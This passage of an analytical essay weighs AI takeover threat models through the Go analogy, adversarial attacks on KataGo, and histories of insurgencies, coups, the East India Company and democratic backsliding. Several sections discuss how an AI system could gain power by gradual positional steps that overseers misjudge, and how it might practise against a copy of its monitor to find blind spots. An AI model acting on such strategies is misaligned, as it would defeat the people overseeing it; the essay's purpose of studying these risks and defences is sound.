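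Even peaceful controls carry some of this risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, a government would have to license new models and restrict those that anyone can download. It might also end up controlling what researchers publish. Each new technology could bring further demands, until the state had permanently expanded its power. A government that decided who could use the strongest systems could also reserve them for itself, and the Forethought report lists exclusive access as a risk factor for a coup. A ban that also applied to the government would reduce this danger, but someone would still have to enforce it.

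### Defences that work without a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor take their model of resilience from computer security. When self-copying programs began to spread across the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often can't defend themselves. Against biological attacks, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

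These measures would be useful on any of the four views, and so would early warning systems, compulsory accident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Wider access to powerful models is riskier. It would give defenders better tools and keep hospitals and banks from all depending on one company's model, but it could also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would be difficult once people had downloaded the models.

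Governments have done little of this so far. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, while a president can pressure a few AI companies with a single order. Governments may also have little time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help those who repair computer systems more than those who attack them.

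Companies also need outside checks, since they can reverse any voluntary pause. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which should make the assessors harder to buy off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. It acknowledges that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation are still an aspiration.

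Most of these defences are designed for attacks and accidents. To resist a gradual loss of power, people would also need a free press, unions that can still bargain, and contracts that let customers leave an AI supplier. Since laws take years to pass, legislators could adopt some limits in advance that take effect automatically, for example when AI systems make more than a set share of an agency's decisions.

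## Whether the analogy with Go holds

People used Go to explain struggles for power long before anyone applied it to AI. The fullest attempt, Scott Boorman's *The Protracted Game* (1969), interprets the Chinese Communists' wars as a game of Go (*weiqi* in Chinese). Go players found serious faults in the book, and most of their objections also apply to the comparison with AI.

### Boorman's reading of Mao's wars

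Boorman believed that Go and Communist strategy might have grown out of the same Chinese tradition. If so, the game would be a more realistic model of that strategy than a theory invented by a Western social scientist. He picked out three features of the game. It is protracted, because one tactical mistake doesn't have to decide the game the way it can in chess. It has a jigsaw pattern, because the board starts empty and either player can place stones deep inside the other's sphere of influence. Groups then surround one another, with no front line and no safe rear area. Victory is relative, because the winner only needs more of the board than the loser.

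The jigsaw image comes from Mao, who used it in 1938 to describe the war against Japan, in a work included in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. In another work from that year, he compared the war to Go because each side was encircling the other in two ways. The Japanese surrounded China as a whole, while Chinese forces surrounded the separate Japanese columns as they advanced. Behind the front, the Japanese surrounded each guerrilla base, such as the one in the Wutai mountains, while the bases and the regular army together surrounded Japanese strongholds, such as the city of Taiyuan. Mao likened battles to the capture of pieces, and the building of bases to moves that dominate empty space.

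Boorman turned this passing comparison into a system in which China is the board, armed forces are the stones, and territory is the land one side controls. Mountains are the corners and deserts are the edges. Corners are the easiest places to enclose in Go, and guerrillas can hold a mountain range for longer than a plain, so the Communists started in the mountains and worked towards the cities.

Manchuria, in the north-east, is one of his main examples. Soviet troops had occupied it at the end of the Second World War, and when they left, the Communists and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists both moved in. Boorman draws the position in early 1946 as a Go board with the Communists as Black and the Nationalists as White. He compares it to an opening in which Takagawa, a leading Japanese professional, judged that White had fallen behind. According to *Siege of Changchun*, the Nationalists won a series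 of victories and regained the city of Changchun by 23 May. Chiang declared a ceasefire on 6 June, which gave the Communists time to recover. By mid-March 1948 they had taken most of Manchuria, and the Nationalists held only small areas around Shenyang, Changchun and Jinzhou.

On a Go board, White would now have three separate groups inside Black's sphere of influence. Time magazine reported that in Changchun, an estimated 160,000 Communist soldiers surrounded a garrison of 100,000 and waited for the city to fall. The garrison's last liberty was four supply planes a day, which barely kept the soldiers alive on half rations. More than 500 civilians starved to death each day. In October, part of the garrison went over to the Communists and the rest surrendered.

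The comparison fits the end of this campaign well, but the beginning much less well. The Communists started with a conventional strategy that sometimes left their forces in positions they could not defend, and recovered only after combining guerrilla and conventional warfare. The ceasefire also has no real counterpart in Go, unless White passes several times in a row while Black keeps playing. Boorman's diagram shows White behind just before the Nationalists' best months. He chose the diagram knowing how the war had ended, so its fit with the war is not evidence that a Go player could have predicted the result.

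### Later uses of the idea

Boorman also applied his theory to the Vietnam War. In *Book by Harvard Senior Explains Chess Game's Influence on Mao* (1969), a student newspaper article, he said that the Americans were repeating many of the Nationalists' errors. He called containment a cardinal error in Go, because an opponent can work behind the lines and cut the containing forces to pieces.

*Learning from the Stones* (Lai, 2004), a study published by the US Army War College, described Go as a "living reflection" of Chinese strategy and diplomacy. Lai likened the American approach to chess, poker, boxing and American football, and recommended that American leaders learn some Go. But he acknowledged that the West had dominated world politics for centuries through superior power, and that strategy is empty without capability.

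Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, drew on both Boorman and Lai in *On China* (2011). According to a review, *Kissinger and China* (Classics of Strategy and Diplomacy, 2011), he argues that a chess player seeks total victory through a decisive battle, while a Go player seeks a relative advantage through encirclement. This contrast is close to the one between the decisive-move and positional views of AI takeover. One of Kissinger's examples is China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979. The Chinese army performed poorly, but the Soviet Union did not help its ally Vietnam militarily, and Kissinger thinks the damage to Soviet credibility may have been a turning point in the Cold War. The reviewer noted that a chess player might object to the contrast and suggested poker as the typical American game of strategy.

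In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, which prompted half-serious talk of a robot uprising. Some commentators were relieved that a machine could be brilliant at Go and still be nowhere near taking over the world. Boorman's book treated Go as a serious model of how to win a war, which suggested that the two abilities might be closer than those commentators thought.

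### The Go players' objections

*Thoughts on the Relationship of Go to On China by Henry Kissinger* (Shotwell, 2011) reprints Shotwell's critical 1987 review of Boorman's book. Mao's many volumes contain only three references to Go, all minor, but they are full of quotations from Sun Tzu and other Chinese writers on war. In Beijing in 1985, Shotwell asked professional players who had played with Mao, or knew people who had, whether Mao used Go to plan his campaigns. They laughed and called it an "old tale". The Nationalists and the Japanese also played Go, so a shared tradition would not explain why the Communists won.

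Adie (1972), in *Chinese Strategic Thinking under Mao Tse-tung*, sided with Boorman, calling the thinking behind Go "an important element in Mao's approach". But his footnote cites Boorman's book, so he adds little independent support. His history of the early Communist forces supports Shotwell's objection that Mao did not choose his ground. The band that took refuge in the Jinggang mountains in 1927 was mostly soldiers from units that had lost an attack on Changsha. They went to the "corner" because they had been beaten elsewhere, and Mao later turned the experience into a principle.

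Shotwell also pointed out that Mao was fighting for the whole of China. A Go player who tries to take the whole board usually loses, because a good opponent can always keep a group of stones alive somewhere. Boorman's third feature, relative victory, therefore does not fit the war he was trying to explain.

The most damaging objection is that Boorman could redraw the board to fit the facts. For 1927, he makes the Communists White, playing against several Black players at once. Against the Japanese, he makes them Black, with extra stones at the start to offset their weakness, but in another version the Japanese get the extra stones. Later he gives an insurgent no extra stones, and the two sides seem to be playing an even game. Shotwell had also come across a Chinese analogy that put the mountains and deserts in the centre of the board. He found that Boorman's diagram of Manchuria left out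 White's last move from the original game, which made White look further behind.

In *Kissinger on China and Go* (2011), Bozulich made the same point with analogies of his own. He argued that China's leaders resemble chess players because they protect the Communist Party as a chess player protects the king. He compared China's licensing of foreign railway technology, which it then sold abroad, to *shogi*, or Japanese chess, in which players can use the pieces they capture. He also described the Vietnam War as a game of Go in which both sides play well but the Americans start with a large handicap. Boorman had earlier compared the war to Go to show that the Americans did not understand the game.

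Bozulich concluded that common sense is usually enough, and that world politics would look much the same if Go did not exist. Nearly every principle of the game has an everyday equivalent, such as keeping your options open or not throwing good money after bad.

Boorman argued that Go could reveal the pattern of events whether or not Chinese leaders consciously thought in terms of the game. He told the student newspaper that he rarely played and was interested in Go mainly as "a theoretical model of strategy". His argument is a reasonable reply to the complaint that Mao seldom mentioned Go, since economists also describe firms as maximising profit even though few managers solve the equations. But an economist's model makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong, while Boorman could change the colours and the board to fit events afterwards.

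If the analogy does not need a conscious player, as he argues, it fits the no-planner view as well as the positional view. An office that loses its experienced staff and its old software has fewer liberties whether an AI system planned this or managers were saving money. The resemblance to Go is therefore not evidence that any AI system is seeking power.

### Where the Go model of AI power breaks down

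The model described earlier treats an AI system's deployments as stones and an organisation's practical ways to withdraw the system as liberties. It takes several assumptions from Go, and some are easier to drop than others.

Go has two players, and everyone can see which stones belong to whom. A company that uses many AI systems may not know whether any of them has aims of its own, or whether they would act together. Suppose one system gives advice, another checks it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having unwanted aims. The chance that both have such aims is 1 per cent if the risks are independent, but it could be 10 per cent if the systems share the same training and the same faults. The company could not tell these two cases apart, whereas a Go player can see whether two stones are connected.

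Defenders can plan for the worst by treating every AI system as a possible opponent. But they can then no longer use the model to tell who is ahead, because a world of loyal systems would look as dangerous as a world of disloyal ones. They would also need to allow for more than two players, since governments, companies and rival AI systems all have their own interests.

Players in Go also take turns. The benefits office in the earlier example had two liberties left and could still save itself by making the next move. If the AI system could move twice in a row, it would remove both liberties before the office could reply. AI systems may act much faster than a legislature, but people are sometimes faster. A developer might need only an hour to cut off access that a system took years to gain. An analyst can still use the model by giving one side extra moves, but a forcing move is worth less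 against an opponent who has time to answer it and make another move.

Go players can see the whole board, and its size is fixed. An AI system might have copies or permissions that nobody knows about, and the decisive-move view depends on such hidden preparation. The analogy can still include hidden moves, because in a variant called phantom Go, players see only their own stones. The economy, unlike the board, can also grow, but growth affects how well people live more than who is in control.

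A more important difference is that Go starts with an empty board, while people start with nearly all the power. Their position is more like a handicap game, in which the weaker player places several stones before play begins. According to Bozulich, a professional can easily beat a strong amateur who has nine extra stones. But with 17, even a player who knows only the basic tactics can stop a professional from making a single living group. A large enough head start can therefore outweigh a large difference in skill. This supports the sceptical view, provided people don't give away the power they start with.

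Part of the model fails because stones in Go never change sides, while people and AI systems can. The Communists outside Changchun urged the soldiers inside to defect, and many eventually did. A developer can retrain an AI system without removing it from any of its jobs, which would be like changing the colour of a living group. A software update could turn a harmless system against its users. An official who works against an AI system might start to support it after taking a job with its developer. No position in politics is therefore as safe as a group with two eyes. Anyone who says that an AI system's gains are secure has to show why people could not make the system or its supporters change sides.

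The analogy also fails because politics, unlike Go, has no agreed end. People would keep trying to reduce an AI system's small lead, and Go doesn't help predict whether they would succeed, because each player places one stone a turn however much territory they hold. In an economy or a war, territory produces taxes, soldiers and data, which help its owner take more. Holding more territory also gives everyone else a reason to unite against the leader.

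Suppose two sides hold 53 and 47 per cent of the power, as in the finished game shown earlier. The stronger side would have everything after about 30 years if its six-point lead grew by a tenth each year, but its lead would be less than one point after 18 years if it shrank by a tenth each year. The whole argument about takeover depends on whether the lead grows or shrinks, which can't be worked out from the rules of Go.

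The model therefore cannot be used to show that small gains add up to a takeover. It may still help describe a single organisation's dependence on AI, as long as the analyst fixes the mapping in advance, which Boorman did not do. For example, the model implies that an organisation with few liberties (alternatives to an AI system) will take a long time to withdraw the system, even if it uses it for only one task, while an organisation with many deployments and many liberties should be able to withdraw it quickly. Researchers could count deployments and liberties in a hundred organisations before testing how long each one takes to switch. The model would be wrong if the number of deployments predicted the delay better than the number of liberties. If liberties were the better predictor, Bozulich could fairly reply that managers already know they should keep a second supplier, but managers would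 at least have a reason to count suppliers before users.

### AlphaGo's positional style

Go programs offer a different kind of evidence because they are AI systems that win by position. When Lai wrote, no computer could beat even a mediocre player. Twelve years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

AlphaGo chose moves by their estimated chance of winning and gave no weight to the size of the win. It would choose a move with a 95 per cent chance of winning by one point over a move with an 85 per cent chance of winning by 20. Near the end of a game it gave up points to remove risks, and people watching sometimes took these moves for small mistakes. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match.

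AlphaGo also made moves that experts had learned to avoid. Players had long discouraged invading the corner early because the usual sequence gives the opponent too much influence. Baker and Fan explain that AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges, which made its corner slightly less secure but kept two ways to continue and gave the opponent less influence. Professionals soon began to experiment with the idea.

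AlphaGo beat Lee and Ke without deceiving them. They could see every stone and knew that it was trying to win, but they lost because it judged the position better than they did. An AI system might likewise gain power through steps that its overseers could see but misjudged, and a monitor that checked only for lies and hidden actions would miss those steps.

However, AlphaGo's willingness to win by half a point is a poor guide to how an AI system seeking power would behave. Accepting so small a margin made sense only because Go has an agreed end. An AI system trying to keep power while people still resisted would have good reason to want a large margin, and gaining one would be harder to disguise as ordinary service.

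### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

A Go program can be far stronger than any person and still lose to an opponent that most amateurs could beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained attacking programs by playing them against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers could use the copy to predict KataGo's replies but could not see its weights.

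Their first attacker exploited the way the game ends. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones across KataGo's much larger area. A human opponent would regard those stones as dead, but under the computer rules that KataGo used, the area around them did not count as KataGo's territory until KataGo captured them. KataGo passed before doing so, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used for KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead).

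Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new attacker. This one won by encirclement. It let KataGo build a ring around some of its stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. A small version looks like this, with the attacker as Black (X) and KataGo as White (O):

```
. X X X X .
X O O O O X
X O X X O X
X O X . O X
X O O O O X
. X X X X .
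```

White has surrounded three black stones, but Black has surrounded White's ring, and the only liberty left to either group is the empty point inside. Black can capture all 12 white stones by playing there, unless White plays there first, which captures the three black stones and saves the ring. Each side is encircling the other, as in Mao's description of the war with Japan. KataGo evaluated its own group as safe until it was too late to save it.

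The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games with ten million steps per move. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned its method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

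KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings in them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved versions and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, hoping to use up the possible attacks. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The improved KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but new attackers beat every defence:

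| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing fix | 4,096 | Original ring | 95.7% |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | Retrained ring | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | Retrained ring | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
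| After nine rounds | 512 | New ring | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring from the final round | 42% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, apparently ready to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented the recapture. This brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input even included which moves the rule made illegal.

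The defences helped somewhat. Attackers had more trouble when KataGo searched further ahead, and the ring attack never regained its original win rate against the developer's improved versions. But the successful new attacks took little computation to train. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds, for example, had used less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation. Since the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never encounter the positions in which its usual play fails. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well networks trained in 2025 and 2026 would resist such attacks.

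These games are a reason to doubt that an AI system with a large lead in general ability would win every contest with people. The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker, so strength at Go is not a single scale. But the attacker could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo. Developers can test their own models this way before release, and may find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. People facing an AI system that was already gaining power would have far fewer chances to experiment.

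An AI system might be able to practise on a copy of the monitor that supervises it, especially if anyone can download that monitor, although it would have no copy of human society to practise on. In the world Christiano describes, where people rely on AI systems to police other AI systems, a monitor could catch almost all misbehaviour in testing and still have a weakness like KataGo's. Adding a second monitor from another developer might not be enough, because Wang and colleagues found that their attack also worked against other Go programs without further training. A human check could help more than the difference in skill suggests, since even a novice Go player can easily learn to defend against the ring.

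## Whether gradual gains suffice without a decisive act: the historical record

The rules of Go can't show whether a small lead in power grows or shrinks, so the best evidence comes from people who tried to win power slowly. A few of them won by accumulation alone. Others used their gains to prepare a decisive act, such as a military offensive, and many failed. This matters for AI because defenders might wait for a decisive act that never comes, or miss the preparations for one by watching only for small gains.

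### Mao's three stages

Protracted war is Mao Zedong's strategy of outlasting a stronger enemy in stages. *On Protracted War* (Mao, 1938), a series of lectures, applied it to the Japanese invasion of China, then almost a year old. Mao was arguing against people who thought China was bound to lose and others who expected it to win quickly. Japan had the stronger army and economy, but it was small, short of soldiers and money, and had little foreign support. China was weak but enormous, so it could lose land and keep fighting while Japan wore itself out.

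In the first stage, Japan attacks and China defends. Chinese armies keep moving and avoid any battle that could destroy them. Mao estimated that Japan would need at least 1.5 million men and up to two years to take the next three cities it wanted. As the Japanese armies advanced, they would leave the land behind them thinly guarded, and guerrillas would set up base areas there.

The second stage is a stalemate. Japan runs short of troops, stops advancing and tries to secure what it holds by setting up puppet governments. Guerrilla warfare becomes the main form of fighting. Mao called this stage both the most trying and the pivotal one, because China's future would depend on it more than on which big cities fell in the first stage. If the guerrillas did well, Japan might keep only about a third of the territory it had occupied.

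The third stage is a counter-offensive. Regular armies attack fortified positions and drive the enemy out, and the guerrillas go back to a supporting role. Mao said the war would not be over until Chinese troops had fought their way to the Yalu River, on the Korean border.

Mao expected that during the stalemate, occupied China would consist of enemy bases, Communist bases and areas that both sides contested. The Communists governed their base areas, where they collected grain and taxes, lowered rents, trained recruits and treated the wounded. In Go terms, the bases were territory and the contested areas were only influence. But in Mao's plan, bases alone could not win the war, however many there were. They allowed a weak army to become a strong one, which then had to win battles.

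Mao thought patience could fail. He acknowledged that big countries often annex small ones, and he explained Italy's conquest of Ethiopia partly by Ethiopia's small size, its isolation and its leaders' mistakes. His forecast for the war with Japan was only partly right. The stalemate came and the bases grew, but no Chinese counter-offensive reached the Yalu. Japan surrendered in August 1945, after the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria. The Communists fought their third stage later, against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists.

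### Bases and battles in the Chinese Civil War

The Communists had already tried to skip the earlier stages. In the summer of 1930, the party leadership under Li Lisan ordered the Red Army to attack large cities, expecting the workers there to rise up and help. The army took Changsha and held it for about ten days, but it failed to take Nanchang, and a second attack on Changsha also failed. The workers did not rise up as expected.

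Building bases could fail too. By the early 1930s, the Communists governed millions of people in and around Jiangxi, in the south-east, and had beaten off several Nationalist attacks. In the campaign of 1933–34, Chiang's armies advanced slowly, built lines of small forts and cut the area off from trade. The Communists abandoned the area in October 1934. About 86,000 people set out on the retreat known as the Long March, and fewer than 10,000 of them reached the north-west a year later. *Problems of Strategy in China's Revolutionary War* (Mao, 1936) sums up the party's lessons from these years, but Mao completed only five chapters and did not write the one on the strategic offensive.

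In Jiangxi, the government gradually encircled its opponents. Defenders can also use a patient strategy, and it works best for the side with more resources.

The Communists finally won with large regular armies. Between September 1948 and January 1949 they fought three huge campaigns, the first of which included the siege of Changchun. The Nationalists lost more than a million soldiers in the three campaigns. In the second, around Xuzhou, each side had more than half a million troops, and millions of peasants from Communist-governed areas carried supplies to the front. In April 1949 the Communists crossed the Yangtze and took Nanjing, the Nationalist capital.

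The bases made these offensives possible but did not replace them. In the summer of 1948, the Nationalists still held most of China's big cities, and the Communists' growing control of the countryside gave them no reason to surrender those cities. The war therefore only partly supports the positional view. Twenty years of accumulation came first, and no single battle decided the result, but the Communists still needed months of open, conventional war to win.

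### The dispute over Mao's influence

The political scientist Francis Grice argues in *The Myth of Mao Zedong and Modern Insurgency* (2019) that Mao's ideas about insurgency were neither original nor influential, even in his own war. He finds much the same ideas in the Maccabean Revolt of the second century BC, the American War of Independence and the writings of Lenin. He also scored Mao's texts from −3 to +3 on how strongly they rejected or supported various themes, and concluded that Mao considered defending fixed positions as important as guerrilla warfare.

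Alex de Jong, one of the book's critics, objects in *A Failed Attempt at Myth-Busting* that Grice's method lumps together lectures, telegrams and letters from different phases of the war, which makes advice that changed with the circumstances look like indecision. Grice also says very little about the Maoist movements in Nepal, India and the Philippines. He discusses Peru's Shining Path, but treats its failure to build a regular army as evidence that it owed little to Mao. De Jong replies that by that standard no defeated insurgency could count as Maoist, since Mao also thought victory was important.

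Whether Mao was original matters little here. If earlier rebels had the same ideas, that suggests weak groups often discover this strategy for themselves, and a weak AI system might too. The argument about Shining Path matters more, because if only movements that reach the third stage count as examples of protracted war, the strategy will seem to work almost every time. The record should include Shining Path as a failure. It governed parts of the Peruvian countryside and carried out attacks in the capital, but it declined quickly after the police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992.

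Nepal's Maoists came closer to winning without a final offensive. They began their war in 1996 and within ten years controlled much of the countryside, but they couldn't take the capital. In 2006 mass protests, which they supported alongside the parliamentary parties, forced the king to give up direct rule. The Maoists signed a peace agreement, won the most seats in the 2008 election and led the next government. The monarchy was gone, but the Maoists had to share power with their rivals and lost the following election, so their gradual gains had won them a large share of power that others could still take back.

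### How often insurgents win

A few famous wars can't show how well slow campaigns usually do. *How Insurgencies End*, a RAND Corporation study by Connable and Libicki (2010), analysed 89 insurgencies and found that the median one lasted ten years. It also found that the longer an insurgency lasted, the more likely the government was to win, although the relationship was weak. This is contrary to the common belief that insurgents win if they merely survive.

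They also found that the wars typically ended quickly when insurgents won, whereas the violence usually died down slowly when governments won, sometimes over years in which neither side realised that the war was effectively over. Quick insurgent victories are what one would expect if slow gains prepare a collapse or an offensive, and they fit poorly with the idea that insurgents gradually absorb a country until nothing is left to fight over.

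Insurgents backed by a foreign state won about two thirds of the wars that had a clear winner. Those whose sponsor withdrew completely won only a fifth. Insurgents with a sanctuary, a safe place to rest and train, were also more likely to win, but a foreign sanctuary helped only if the host offered it willingly. These are correlations, and some sponsors may have abandoned movements that were already losing. Insurgents rarely won in urbanised, middle-income countries. They didn't need to be militarily strong, and strength sometimes worked against them because it alarmed the government into fighting harder, as in Colombia and Sri Lanka. This result favours the positional view, which holds that an AI system would do best to avoid looking like a threat.

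*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) used a larger sample of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. To qualify, a war had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels had to use guerrilla tactics and seek the support of the population. The paper counted a war as a government win if the government destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without political concessions. It counted a war as a loss if the government gave in to all or nearly all of the rebels' demands, and as a draw if the outcome fell in between.

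| | Government wins before the First World War | Government wins after it |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers | 81% | 40% |
| Other states | 80% | 33% |

Lyall and Wilson blame the change mainly on motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, and learned a lot about those people by doing so. Modern armies bring in their own fuel and spare parts and live on isolated bases, so they have more trouble telling insurgents from everyone else. They punish the wrong people and drive them to join the rebellion. In the data, governments were more likely to lose if they had highly mechanised armies, were foreign occupiers, or faced rebels with outside support. Rough terrain made no clear difference, which fits poorly with Boorman's idea that mountains act like the corners in Go.

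The two studies seem to disagree about who usually wins, but part of the difference comes from how they define winning. In the percentages above, every draw counts as a failure for the government. In Djibouti, for example, Afar rebels disbanded in exchange for concessions that included two cabinet posts, but they were nowhere near controlling the state. The Dupuy Institute's *Insurgencies, Civil Conflicts, And Messy Endings* (2017) gives a different count, of 83 insurgencies, interventions and stabilisation operations since the Second World War. The side fighting the insurgents succeeded in 42 of them, but in about a third of those it did not achieve lasting stability. Another 11 cases had no clear result.

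Lyall and Wilson's figures also make it hard to tell what accumulation achieved by itself, because they include partly conventional wars if the guerrilla phase lasted longer than the conventional one. For example, they count China from 1945 to 1949 as a government defeat by insurgents, although huge conventional battles decided that war. The rate at which governments failed is therefore an upper limit on how often guerrillas took power through slow gains alone, and the true rate is probably much lower.

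RAND's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012) tested 20 approaches to fighting insurgents. Governments that used one effective practice tended to use several, and the balance of good and bad practices alone separated every win from every loss. Governments that used repression often won a phase of the war but usually not the war itself. Those that started badly could still win, which gives the sceptical view some support, since people could respond late to a slow campaign and still recover. RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) extended the research to all 71 insurgencies that began and ended between 1944 and 2010, with data on nearly 300 factors in each.

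### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. When plotters attempted a coup in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne expected to record the outcome within a week. The median insurgency takes ten years to reach an outcome.

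*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an online analysis, points out that failed plotters face prison, exile or death, so they go ahead only with some assurance of success. An even success rate among attempted coups therefore doesn't mean that everyone who plans one has an even chance. The analysis counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about one per country every 25 years. Most would-be plotters presumably weighed their chances and decided against an attempt.

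The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Counting plots that stayed secret would lower the rate further, but governments also invent plots to justify repression, which is partly why Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out.

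Officers who attempt coups already have troops, rank and access to the capital, while most insurgents start with none of them. Comparing these rates with those for insurgencies therefore does not show that an AI system should prefer a coup. An AI system that advises a ministry is in some ways more like the officer. But the officer usually spent years rising through the army before he could attempt a coup, so many coups come at the end of a slow accumulation of positions.

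### The East India Company

People who thought China was doomed in 1938 often cited the British conquest of India, in which a small country subdued a very large one. Mao answered that British capitalism had been rising during that conquest, while Japan was now in decline, and that India had fought without allies.

For most of that time, the conqueror was a trading company, not the British state. In 1757 the East India Company was in dispute with the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. Its commander, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 soldiers to Plassey to face the nawab's army of around 50,000. Clive had made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, whose troops mostly stood aside. The Company then made Mir Jafar nawab, and he paid it and its officers enormous sums. Plassey was more like a coup than a conquest, and it gave the Company influence over Bengal but not formal control.

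The Company gained control through tax revenue. It won another victory, at Buxar, in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for a fixed yearly payment. The nawab kept his title, and Indian officials still did most of the work. But the Company could now pay its Indian soldiers out of Indian taxes, so each gain helped pay for the next.

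It extended the method through alliances. A ruler accepted Company troops for his protection, paid for them and gave up an independent foreign policy. An example with invented numbers shows how dangerous this could be. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year, needs 70 for his court and officials, and owes the Company 35 for its troops. He is 5 short. If the Company takes land that yields 5 a year to cover the debt and keeps sending the same bill, the next year goes worse, and the shortfall doubles every year:

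| Year | Ruler's revenue | Shortfall | Revenue left after he gives up land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 3 | 85 | 20 | 65 |
| 4 | 65 | 40 | 25 |

In four years the ruler loses three quarters of his income without fighting a battle, though the first year's concession looks small. Real bargains varied, and handing over land could also cancel part of what a ruler owed. In 1801 the ruler of Awadh gave up about half his territory to settle the East India Company's demands. He could hardly refuse, since the troops protecting him belonged to the Company.

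This is the best historical example of a lead that grows by itself, but it still involved force. The Company fought major wars against Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs, and annexed the Punjab only in 1849. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the British kept control by violently crushing the revolt. No single act was decisive. Historians often date British rule from the Battle of Plassey in 1757, but few people in Bengal could have known at the time that it had begun.

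No one carried out a master plan, either. In 1784 Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", and the Company made its largest gains after that. Its directors in London often complained about the cost of wars their own officials had started. The conquest therefore falls somewhere between the positional and no-planner views, because ambitious people sought power and money at every step but hardly any of them were trying to conquer India.

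The East India Company later lost its power in India to a stronger institution, the British Parliament, which began to regulate it in 1773 and took over its government of India in 1858. The people who had lost power to the Company did not get it back.

### Elected leaders who remove the checks on their power

Leaders can also dismantle a democracy without a coup. In a 2016 article, "On Democratic Backsliding", the political scientist Nancy Bermeo described how elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, a process she called "executive aggrandizement". They usually use legal means, such as new laws, referendums and the appointment of loyal judges. In a 2019 article, Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg examined declines in democracy since 1900 and found that recent ones were mostly gradual and kept up an appearance of legality.

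Gradual gains were followed by an open seizure of power in Venezuela and an election defeat in Poland. Hugo Chávez, who took office in 1999, and his successor Nicolás Maduro filled Venezuela's Supreme Court with allies over many years. This prepared the way for the government to seize power openly once an election threatened its gains. When the opposition won control of the legislature in 2015, the court blocked its laws, and in 2017 the government set up a new assembly that took over the legislature's powers. In Poland, the Law and Justice party gained control of the constitutional court and state television after 2015 but lost its majority in the 2023 election. Its opponents returned to government, although judges and a president aligned with Law and Justice slowed their attempts to undo the changes.

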